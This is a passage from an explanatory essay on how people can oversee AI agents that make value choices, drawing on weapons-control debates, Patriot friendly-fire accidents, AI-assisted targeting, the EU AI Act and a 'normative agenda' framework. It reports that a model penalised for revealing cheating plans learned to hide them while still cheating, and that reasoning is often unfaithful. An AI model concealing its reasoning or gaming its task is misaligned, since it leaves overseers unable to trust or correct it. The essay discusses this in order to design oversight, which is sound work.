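Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that models can list more morally relevant points than they mention when discussing a dilemma. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. When three leading models wrote their own checklists, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, but when the same models discussed the dilemmas, they scored only 68% to 72%. Part of the gap may come from the format, since a long generic list will match many points. Even a very small model's checklists covered 81%.

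In all these tests, the model is told that it is dealing with a moral question, whereas the city's agent is only asked for a ranking. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, tested a situation closer to the agent's by having ten models book excursions for customers who never mentioned animals. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and two of the seven available options involved fighting bulls. Across the 13 scenarios, an agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time and the worst two 19%.

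The researchers then changed the agent's background instructions to describe a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, even though the instructions did not say which excursions to avoid. The models evidently had some relevant knowledge that they did not use until the instructions mentioned the value. Writing "future residents matter" into an agent's instructions would help a city in the same way, but only if the city had already noticed the question.

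The models may have noticed the animals and still scored low by giving customers what they asked for, since the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request. Nobody has tested what human travel agents would book, and people disagree about whether some of the activities, such as camel rides, are wrong.

The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They scored higher in scenarios where more of the public discussion of the activity was about animal welfare. Thirteen scenarios are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, agents will be best at noticing the value questions that people already argue about, and a city will need the most help with the rest.

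There is still little evidence from agents at work. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, found no benchmark that met all its criteria, one of which concerns whether a model notices what is morally salient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models that score well on moral judgement can still act destructively as agents when their goals conflict or they face social pressure.

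### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

If the official does notice the 3.5% and asks the agent why it used that figure, she will get a fluent answer that may not describe how the agent chose it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a model may instead be justifying an answer after the fact, or the text may support the computation without describing it.

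Researchers can test faithfulness by slipping a hint into a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 models with publicly available weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers look for information in a model's internal states that is missing from its written reasoning.

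Training can also make the text less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out and often still cheated. Value choices could disappear from an agent's reports in the same way. If users give better ratings to reports without awkward caveats, and developers train on those ratings, the agent may learn to leave out the discount rate it used.

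Buyers can't easily compare suppliers on this point. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although outside researchers have evaluated 18 frontier models with a common method.

Unfaithful reasoning is less of a problem for the road-safety ranking, because the official can check what decided the ranking by changing the rate in the spreadsheet, whatever the agent tells her. She needs the agent's honesty only to learn why it picked 3.5%, and the council can judge whether 3.5% is a good rate without knowing the reason.

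She has no such check if the agent ranks housing applications by reading them and forming an overall impression, because there is no cell to change. The agent's own account may be the only explanation she gets. She can still alter one detail, such as the applicant's age, and run the application again, but she has to guess which details to try. A city that wants to understand value choices therefore has a reason to make its agents use explicit formulas where it can, even if a formula reflects the applications less accurately.

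### Humans can't explain their judgements either

People are often poor judges of their own reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt described people who stuck to a moral verdict after they had run out of arguments for it. An official who always uses a 5% discount rate may sincerely say she bases it on the return on other investments when she is really copying her first boss. It would seem unfair to demand more insight from an AI agent than from her.

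One reply is that other people can question her and hold her to her answers. Suppose she tells the council that she used 3.5% because it is the standard rate, and a councillor asks whether she would also use it for a vaccination programme. If she says yes, she has to explain why she ignores the Treasury's lower rate for health. If she says no, she has to name a relevant difference between vaccines and safer roads. Even if her original reason was an afterthought, either answer limits what she can do from then on without having to explain herself.

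An agent is in some ways easier to question than a person. The city can give it the same task with a vaccination programme in place of the road scheme and see which rate it picks. If the city does this in a separate session with no shared memory, the agent can't adjust its answer to match the earlier one, as a person might. But an agent without a record of its original reasoning can only reconstruct an explanation from the finished report, as a stranger would.

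Holding the agent to an answer is harder. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and correct her if she has misunderstood, but a conversation is not guaranteed to change an agent's underlying dispositions. The agent may agree on Monday that 1.5% is the right rate for lives and use 3.5% on Thursday. The city can prevent this by adding the answer to the agent's standing instructions and checking later rankings against it. People could then rely on the stated reason, but only because the city enforces it. An official who goes back on her word also risks her reputation and perhaps her job, while the agent risks nothing comparable.

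For this reason, a person has to adopt the explanation as her own. The official can do so if she can defend the ranking before the council without the agent's help, by explaining what rate it uses, what the alternatives were and what would change the result. She has to do more than sign, but she does not have to check every formula. One person then also has the understanding that tracing requires. She does not need to know whether the agent's stated reason was its real one, because the council can now examine her reason instead.

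## Timely intervention: stopping or correcting the machine

Control also requires that a person can act on what she knows in time to make a difference. An official who understands why scheme A came first can do nothing about it if the builders have already dug up the road. With a weapon, a person might choose the target herself, approve the machine's choice, cancel an attack or switch the weapon off.

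### Five levels of control

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, sorted these possibilities into levels for delegates to the United Nations talks. The table paraphrases the levels from his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) and adds an equivalent for the road-safety agent.

| Level | Weapon | Road-safety agent | If the person does nothing |
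|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The official compares the schemes herself | Nothing happens |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | The agent offers rankings at several discount rates and she picks one | Nothing happens |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | The agent sends her one ranking to sign | Nothing happens |
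| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | The ranking goes to the council at five o'clock unless she objects | It goes ahead |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks alone | The agent publishes the ranking | It goes ahead |

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the person has enough time and quiet to deliberate. He rejects the other three. His rejection of level 3 is surprising, since a weapon that can't fire without a person's approval seems to be under that person's control.

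His reasons come from psychology. Fast, automatic thinking starts first, and slower, deliberate thinking needs attention that stress or hurry can easily disrupt. Automatic thinking tends to accept suggestions, suppress doubt and build a story from whatever evidence is in view. Someone who expects fighters may see people loading rakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles. A man firing a gun looks like a combatant until the observer looks around and notices a wolf among the man's goats. If a computer has already labelled him a target, automation bias makes the observer less likely to look around.

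Sharkey cites a 2006 study in which the engineer Mary Cummings tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. He also warns that people tend to accept the top entry in a ranked list, and the council receives its road schemes in such a list.

One experiment with a missile interface can't establish that approval always fails. Sharkey's own conditions for meaningful control are awareness of the situation, the ability to notice changes, active thought, time to deliberate and a way to abort. A reviewer at level 3 could meet all of these if she had an hour and her own sources of information, while a hurried reviewer could fail them even at level 2. A supervisor at level 4 could also meet or fail them. In the version by Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), she can override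 the program and abort the attack, but no time limit is mentioned. The levels specify who makes the final decision, but how much control that person has also depends on what she knows and how much time she has.

### Approval and veto

Approval and veto differ most when the operator says nothing. Suppose a program proposes 100 strikes, five of them unlawful, and an operator has time to examine 60. Even if she judges those perfectly, about two of the unlawful strikes will be among the 40 she never reaches. If the weapon needs her approval, none of those 40 strikes happens, which prevents the two unlawful ones but also 38 lawful ones. If she only has a veto, all 40 go ahead. Sharkey objects that relying on a veto reverses the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians.

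Operators can also believe that a system needs their approval when it will act unless they veto it. In a scenario that the legal scholar Lena Trabucco wrote for the Modern War Institute, a drone prompts its operators to authorise a strike on a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating, and believes the drone is waiting for an answer, when it fires with one second left because its software treats silence as permission. The strike kills six non-combatants.

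Trabucco also argues that requiring approval gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. American experience with the Patriot air-defence system supports her. After two accidents in 2003, the Air Force had to authorise each Patriot launch individually. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission.

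Which default is better depends on the costs of the two errors. Let b be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, H the harm done when a wrong action goes ahead, and D the cost of holding up a right one. For the cases that nobody reaches in time, approval is the better rule if

b × H > (1 − b) × D

When a missile is approaching a barracks, waiting for approval would do enormous harm, and a veto may be the only workable form of control. For the road-safety agent, waiting usually means a day's delay. If one in a hundred of its rankings is bad, the city should require approval as long as a bad ranking does more than 99 times as much damage as a day's wait. Building the wrong road scheme easily does that much damage, but wrongly declining a meeting may not. The main argument for vetoes in war, that waiting does too much harm, therefore seldom applies to office work.

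### Switching a weapon off

Measure D in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which asks for timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism, doesn't define "timely". The requirement makes sense only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to take effect < time until the harm is final

Suppose the circling munition takes 40 seconds from matching a signal to hitting its source. If the operator needs 15 seconds to notice that the signal comes from an airport and 20 to decide, and the radio link takes another 10, her command arrives five seconds late even though her stop button works. An enemy may also jam the link, which is a good reason to add a self-destruct timer. But a timer only protects people the weapon would have reached later, not those near its first target.

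### The Patriot accidents of 2003

A trained crew was operating the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the jet's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. They also knew little about the surrounding airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The American investigation found no negligence, and the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the crew had followed existing procedures.

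Sharkey presents the Tornado as a case of a rushed veto, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like approval. An American task force, quoted by MIT Technology Review, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". If the British account is right, the case is even more troubling for anyone who relies on human approval, because the crew actively decided to fire and still repeated the machine's mistake.

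The second accident happened after commanders had tried to add a human check. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the system was still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit an American F-18, killing the pilot.

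The same problem can arise with an office agent. An official might click "finalise" to check the layout of a ranking without knowing that, under the current settings, this makes the agent send it to the council.

Hawley thinks these accidents were predictable. American policy required "positive human control" of such systems but never clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. One general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and even good crews struggle to stay alert when almost nothing happens.

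The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Mistaken identity also remains a danger outside Patriot units. In December 2024, an American warship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

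### A target every 86 seconds

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 raised the same concern about software that recommends targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, and Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. This was decision support with humans formally in charge, not an autonomous weapon, and it belongs at level 2 or 3 on Sharkey's scale. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

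O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Each target may have been reviewed for longer than that, because fifty officers working in parallel could have given each one 72 minutes, and the military may have examined many of them before the war. But one person could not have reviewed them all with any care in that time. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises a similar worry, that officers who supposedly check every target may rely too much on the system.

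On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, puts the number of children at 123. According to that report, Pentagon investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven had contributed to the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

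If the reports about outdated images are correct, extra minutes with the same file might not have saved the school. A reviewer sees a coherent case for the target in the file, but not the evidence against it. The reviewer would have needed a reason to look for a newer image, and people rarely come up with one when they are thinking automatically. In the Washington Institute's analysis, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. She also describes what speed can achieve, citing a general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence about threats to pilots from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

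People made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He worries most about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary on the war, criticizes the lack of an American rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. A pause would come too late for the first victims, but it wouldn't depend on a reviewer noticing the error in an individual file.

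### What intervention presupposes

To intervene in time, a person needs a recognisable moment to step in, a signal that something is wrong, and enough time before the harm becomes irreversible. Some value choices meet these conditions much better than others.

In the road-safety ranking, an overseer has a clear moment to intervene, when the agent puts a discount rate into the formula, but other value choices have no such moment. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a research leader's agent forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever it helps a conversation along. Each time, the manuscript is relevant and the correspondent has asked for it. After half a dozen emails, confidential work is circulating far more widely than her institution's norms allow. No single email was clearly wrong, so an overseer who stopped the sixth would struggle to explain why she had allowed the fifth.

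A signal is often missing too. The Patriot crews could in principle have learned that their targets were friendly, because other radars were tracking friendly planes. A questionable discount rate triggers no alarm, since every cell in the spreadsheet calculates correctly, and the agent may not have identified the rate as a value question to report. Where the choice is spread over many steps, the only signal may be statistical. Suppose the research leader's agent declines 30% of meeting requests in general but 60% of those from students, and five students write each week. In the first week it declines about three of them. This is weak evidence of bias, because an even-handed agent with a 30% rate would decline three or more out of five in 16% of weeks. After four weeks it has declined about 12 out of 20, and an even-handed agent would decline 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The pattern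 is now clear, but the agent has already turned away about six more students than it should have. The leader will see the pattern only if somebody has sorted the refusals by type of correspondent.

Office work usually leaves more time to intervene than combat does. The council can usually wait a week before choosing a scheme, and the research leader can write to the students and offer new dates, although one of them may have missed a deadline by then. But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time, because a rate of 3.5% will still be in the spreadsheet next week. With the Tornado, a short delay alone would probably have changed the system's reading.

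### How many reviewers?

An organisation that can't count on a signal might have people review every value choice. Suppose it runs 50 agents, each of which handles 320 items a day, or 40 an hour for eight hours. If 10% of the items involve a value choice and each review takes five minutes, the daily load is

50 × 320 × 0.10 × 5 = 8,000 minutes

A reviewer who works eight hours has 480 minutes, so the organisation needs 16.7 full-time reviewers, or about 17. In general,

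reviewers = agents × items per agent per day × share with a value choice × minutes per review / working minutes per reviewer per day

Because the factors multiply, small changes in the assumptions can have large effects. If the agents work around the clock at the same pace, the organisation needs 50 reviewers, one for each agent. If reviewers can concentrate for only six hours a day, the original estimate rises from 17 reviewers to 23.

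Seventeen reviewers are not obviously too many, since the organisation would need about 333 people to do all 16,000 items themselves at ten minutes each. Reviewing only the value choices would use up about 5% of the labour saved, whereas Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of delegating to it. The agents would also have to wait for answers, and these delays could cost more than the reviewers' salaries.

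The quality of the reviews is a bigger problem than their cost. Each reviewer would judge 96 value choices a day, and most would look fine, which encourages automation bias. The calculation also assumes that the right 10% has already been found. If the agents recognise three in four value choices and wrongly flag 5% of everything else, they send 1,920 cases a day for review. Handling those cases takes 20 reviewers, and nobody sees the 400 value choices that the agents miss.

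The organisation could review fewer cases instead. The table is based on the assumptions that 2% of value choices have high stakes and that reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of those.

| What people review | Cases per day | Reviewers needed | What they mainly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value choice | 1,600 | 16.7 | Patterns that no single case reveals |
| A random 5% | 80 | 0.8 | 95% of one-off errors |
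| High-stakes choices only | 32 | 1.0 | Small choices that add up |

Random sampling is good at finding choices that agents make repeatedly. If an agent makes the same questionable choice k times, the chance that a 5% sample includes at least one instance is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 51% for 14 instances and 95% for 59. A default discount rate that the agents use 60 times a day will therefore very likely appear in the first day's sample, though the reviewer still has to recognise it as a value choice. Sampling is poor at preventing a single bad decision. If people check the sample after the agents have acted, the review is also too late for the cases in it and mainly improves later ones.

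Reviewing only high-stakes cases gives people three times as long for each and lets them stop an action before it happens. They would see the contract for a road scheme but never a declined meeting with a student. Combining the two methods takes fewer than two full-time reviewers, and the organisation could add a weekly count of refusals by type of person. That count would reveal the students' problem only if someone had thought to count students separately.

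### What Article 14 requires

European law already requires human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Baum and colleagues set out, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
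- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

Most of these are abilities that an overseer may never use. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

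Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An agent that assesses who is eligible for public benefits is on the high-risk list, but one that ranks road schemes for a budget probably isn't. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on the list and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A city should check the current timetable for its type of system before assuming that Article 14 already applies.

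Where the article does apply, it is better suited to correcting a single output than a pattern of outputs. An overseer can reverse a decision to deny one family benefits. It is less clear that monitoring for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" would lead her to notice the system's discount rate, because a system that consistently uses 3.5% is neither malfunctioning nor behaving unusually.

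### Where intervention works

Intervention carries over best from weapons to value choices that an agent makes in one identifiable step. The city can require approval before the agent publishes a ranking or commits money, since a computer can detect both events without understanding ethics. A road contract is expensive enough to justify an hour of an official's time. If a choice is easy to reverse, the agent can act without approval, provided that someone reviews the choice while a correction can still help.

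The form of the approval matters too. The city could move from level 3 to level 2 by having the agent present "A at 3.5%" and "B at 1.5%" side by side without recommending either, so the official has to choose. It could also ask her to write down the rate she thinks is right before she sees any result. If she writes 2% and the ranking used 3.5%, the difference gives her the signal that the spreadsheet would not have given. Both steps are quick and make it harder to sign without thinking.

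Neither would have helped the students, because there was no ranking to sign and no single refusal was worth an hour of anyone's time. The research leader can stop her agent at any time, but she won't know when to unless she has decided beforehand which pattern of refusals should make it hand the decision back to her.

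## Control set before the machine acts

Armed forces make most of their decisions about a strike before anyone launches a weapon. In a post on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. She flies within range and presses a switch when the computer suggests the best moment. She probably never sees the compound, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. She does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse whether the attack is lawful. By Roff and Moyes's standard, under which pressing a button on a computer's cue is not enough, it is doubtful that she has substantive control, although an F-16 is not an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof thinks we should ask whether the military organisation controls the strike, rather than whether the pilot does.

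### Six phases of a NATO strike

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, reconstructs how NATO plans its strikes from the alliance's doctrine and from conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. First, NATO's governing council decides to intervene, sets political aims and approves broad categories of targets, such as air defences. Six phases follow, which can overlap:

1. The force commander turns the political aims into specific military tasks and passes on any restrictions, for example on harm to civilians.
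2. Staff look for targets that would serve those tasks. They check that the intelligence is correct and that an attack would be lawful, and the commander approves a ranked list.
3. Specialists choose a means for each target, which need not be lethal, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions in detail, including precautions to protect civilians, and carry them out.
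6. Staff assess whether the strikes worked and were lawful, and the results inform the next round of objectives.

People use judgement in every phase, and legal judgement mainly in phases 2, 3 and 5. Nobody fires a weapon until late in phase 5. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of the targeting work.

A bomb in the wrong part of an oil refinery, for example, could start a fire that endangers the population and destroys the plant for good. Analysts may therefore need months, and the help of a refinery expert, to find a better point to strike or a way to disable the plant without explosives. By the time a pilot takes off, other people have decided whether to attack the refinery, where, by what means and at what risk to civilians.

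An autonomous weapon could take the pilot's place in this process. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) concludes that many uses of such weapons would be lawful if states followed similar steps and humans still decided when and how to use them. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, includes an earlier stage of control, when developers set the boundaries of a weapon's behaviour. She also counts the planner's choice of environment as control, since a weapon that is dangerous in a city may pose little risk to civilians in a desert or at sea.

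Control shared by many people can also fail at many points. The pilot trusts the planners, who trust the analysts. If the reports about outdated images of the school in Minab are correct, the failure there began with the intelligence checks in phase 2, and a careful pilot could have done little about it. Software now does part of this earlier work. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of targets ahead of a conflict, and notes that the American Maven system can automate parts of the targeting workflow. An army can't defend an autonomous strike by pointing to human control in phase 2 if the people in that phase only approved a list generated by a computer.

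### No changes to the mission without a human

Humans control a weapon through decisions made before launch only as long as the weapon keeps to those decisions. Measure C in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS therefore asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. According to Reaching Critical Will, some participants in the talks were uneasy about the word "significantly".

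Small changes made by a weapon's software can add up to a large one. Suppose a circling munition may search 25 square kilometres, and its software widens the area by 5% each time it finds nothing. No single step looks significant, but after ten steps the munition is searching about 41 square kilometres, and the commander checked only 25 of them for civilians. A rule limiting such changes would be safer if it compared each new area with the commander's original setting instead of the previous area.

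The United Nations transcript shows that the chair used "material" throughout the September 2026 revision because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. An engineer would still have to guess what counts as "material". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the final session, paraphrases the rule without any such qualifier, saying that only a human may change the target and mission parameters.

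The stricter version suits office agents well. Many agents keep notes between tasks. If an official accepts a ranking that used a discount rate of 3.5%, the agent may note that "the city uses 3.5%" and apply that rate from then on, although nobody chose it as a standing rule. The city can let the agent propose changes to its instruction file but lock the file so that only a person can save them. However, locking the file does not keep the agent's interpretation of it from changing. The agent may understand an instruction such as "fairness to future residents" differently in March and in June, even though the wording is the same.

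### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues offer the fullest application of control in advance to AI agents. They start from the way managers delegate. A manager sets goals and limits, leaves her subordinate to work, and reviews the results. This works partly because the subordinate has absorbed the organisation's values through training and daily contact. Since nobody can rely on an agent to have done so, its principal has to write down her distal reasons, the plans and values behind the task. The resulting document, the normative agenda, has four kinds of content:

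- purposes, which specify what the agent should pursue and what takes priority when aims conflict
- authorisation boundaries, which specify the actions, tools, data and people that are in or out of scope
- considerations, which are the values, role commitments and institutional norms to weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- escalation triggers, which are the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back, such as uncertainty, novelty, high stakes or a drift across many actions

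The main example is a research leader's secretary agent, which handles dozens of items an hour. Each of its refusals is defensible, but together they shut out students who want supervision. In her agenda, the leader could list supervision among the purposes, bar the agent from sending out unpublished manuscripts, and explain that students often have good reasons for asking at short notice. She could also add a trigger that requires the agent to show her all five requests if it declines three of the five students who write in a typical week.

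This trigger would go off in about 68% of weeks if the agent turned down 60% of students, so she would probably discover the pattern within two weeks. If an even-handed agent declined 30% of everyone's requests, the trigger would go off in 16% of weeks, and she would have to look at five emails for each false alarm. Separate software should do the counting, because she can't rely on an agent to report a pattern it hasn't detected.

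The considerations in an agenda are defaults that new facts can override. As a researcher, the leader may decline unsolicited media requests, and the agent can normally do so for her. But if the journalist making the request turns out to be a long-standing collaborator, that permission lapses. She doesn't have to foresee this exception, as long as the agent understands why the default exists. Many defaults also come with her job, so she doesn't have to specify them all herself.

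An agenda is effective only if something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three complementary ways to do this. Alignment disposes the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda. Internal containment limits what the agent can do whatever its disposition, for example by withholding a tool. External containment adds safeguards around the agent, such as a monitor that stops it and calls a person when a trigger condition is met.

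### A cycle of writing, running and inspecting

The leader will not get her agenda right the first time, so Baum and colleagues describe a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda and may test it on simulated cases. In the runtime phase, the agent works under it. In the inspection phase, she checks the agent's actions against the agenda, then revises the agenda for the next round.

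Inspection can reveal commitments she holds but never wrote down. When she sees a week of refused students, she realises how much supervision matters to her. Inspection can also reveal cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked, and it gives other people, such as the students, a chance to object. Some rounds are short, as when the agent asks about one email before sending it. Others take months, and she may have to rewrite much of the agenda when she changes jobs.

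This cycle places three demands on the technology:

- Articulability means that the system can take in reasons along with their exceptions and relative weights. A system that reduces the agenda to a closed list of rules fails this demand, even if it happens to decide each case correctly.
- Inspectability means that a person can compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, across many actions as well as one at a time. A million accurate justifications would fail, because nobody could read them.
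- Modifiability means that a revision reaches the agent's behaviour reliably and before the next inspection. If every new consideration required retraining the model, the cycle would stall.

The three demands concern the system's capacities, so a leader can have excellent technology and still write a poor agenda.

### An agenda for the road-safety agent

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and leave institutions for later work. For the road-safety agent, the simplest solution is to treat the official as the principal and have her write the agenda within limits that the council sets. A short version might read:

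- Purpose: rank road-safety schemes of equal cost by the lives they save.
- Boundaries: the agent may read accident records and draft rankings. It may not publish a ranking, commit money or edit this agenda.
- Considerations: present and future residents both matter, and the council accepts any discount rate from 0% to 5% as reasonable. A life does not count for less because of the person's age or neighbourhood.
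- Triggers: the agent refers a ranking to the official if the winner changes within that range of rates, or if the result depends on a question that this agenda does not answer.

Suppose scheme C saves 9 lives now at a school crossing, and scheme D saves 13 lives in four years beside a care home. At a 5% discount rate, D counts as 10.7 lives, and at lower rates it counts as more, so D ranks first across the whole range. Counting years of life would favour the children, but the line about age rules that method out. The agent can therefore rank D first without asking anyone. For schemes A and B, the agenda still leaves the choice to the official.

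Now suppose that schemes E and F both take effect this year. E saves 6 residents, and F saves 4 residents and 5 commuters from the next town. F ranks first by 9 to 6 if everyone counts, but E ranks first by 6 to 4 if only residents do. The purpose refers to lives and the considerations refer to residents, so a careful reader could defend either ranking. If the agent notices the ambiguity, the last trigger sends the case to the official. If it counts everyone in the accident records, it ranks F first and nobody learns about the ambiguity.

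The agenda can fail in other ways too. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which the table applies to the city.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It does not settle whether commuters count | The official adds a line |
| Translation: the system can't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | The software reduces it to "maximise lives saved" | The supplier changes the software |
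| Compliance: the agent departs from the agenda while it works | It uses 3.5% throughout and never tests the range | The supplier or the city adds a check that blocks such rankings |
| Inspection: nobody compares the results with the agenda | The official files the records unread, or can't make sense of them | The city gives her time, or the supplier provides better records |

To the council, all four look like a bad ranking. An official who responds to each one by adding another line will fix only the specification failures.

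### Values don't form a list

Staff can check every entry on a target list, even if there are thousands, but nobody can list every value question that a year of rankings will raise. Military forces also strike targets that appear during an operation, so they cannot list everything in advance either. But lawyers can apply an existing body of law to a new target, while the official has nothing comparable to consult about commuters.

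Baum and colleagues agree that a complete list is impossible, but argue that an agenda needs only the reasons the principal can state now, in a form she can revise. They assume that general considerations are useful even though, as Jonathan Dancy argues, a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. This working assumption lies between the view that a complete moral code exists, which the principal could copy out, and the view that every case is unique, in which case general considerations would not help the agent. They would drop the assumption if repeated revision produced a stable set of general rules.

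This is a good defence of writing an incomplete agenda, but it does not settle the questions the agenda leaves out. A commander can order a weapon to hold fire when it meets anything not on its target list. The road-safety agent has no equivalent while it continues to rank, because it must count the commuters fully, partly or not at all, and each option is a value choice. It can stay neutral only by stopping to ask, and it can do that only if it recognises the question. Later inspection may catch what the agent missed in time to correct a draft ranking, but not in time to help a student who has already missed a deadline.

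Values also conflict. If the city adds "favour neglected districts" to the agenda, this will sooner or later clash with counting every life equally. Baum and colleagues expect each round of the cycle to leave the agenda more refined. That seems optimistic, because each addition can conflict with the lines already there. Going from ten considerations to twenty raises the number of pairs that might clash from 45 to 190. Developers revise their models' specifications too, and the stress test of twelve models still found contradictions in those specifications. An official who adds a line after every surprise may end up with an agenda that supports almost any ranking, so she should also merge and delete lines.

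### When the principal is unsure

The agenda is supposed to express the principal's values, but Baum and colleagues accept that she may not know what they are, and that two careful people in the same job could write different agendas in good faith. They therefore propose making the agenda revisable, open to challenge by those it affects, and explicit about what remains undecided. The road-safety agenda, for example, gives a range of rates to show that the council has not settled on one.

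An official who dislikes referrals might try to remove the doubt by averaging. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that 1.5% is the right rate for lives and a 40% chance that it is 5%. Scheme B counts as 12.1 lives at the lower rate and 8.6 at the higher, so its average is

0.6 × 12.1 + 0.4 × 8.6 = 10.7

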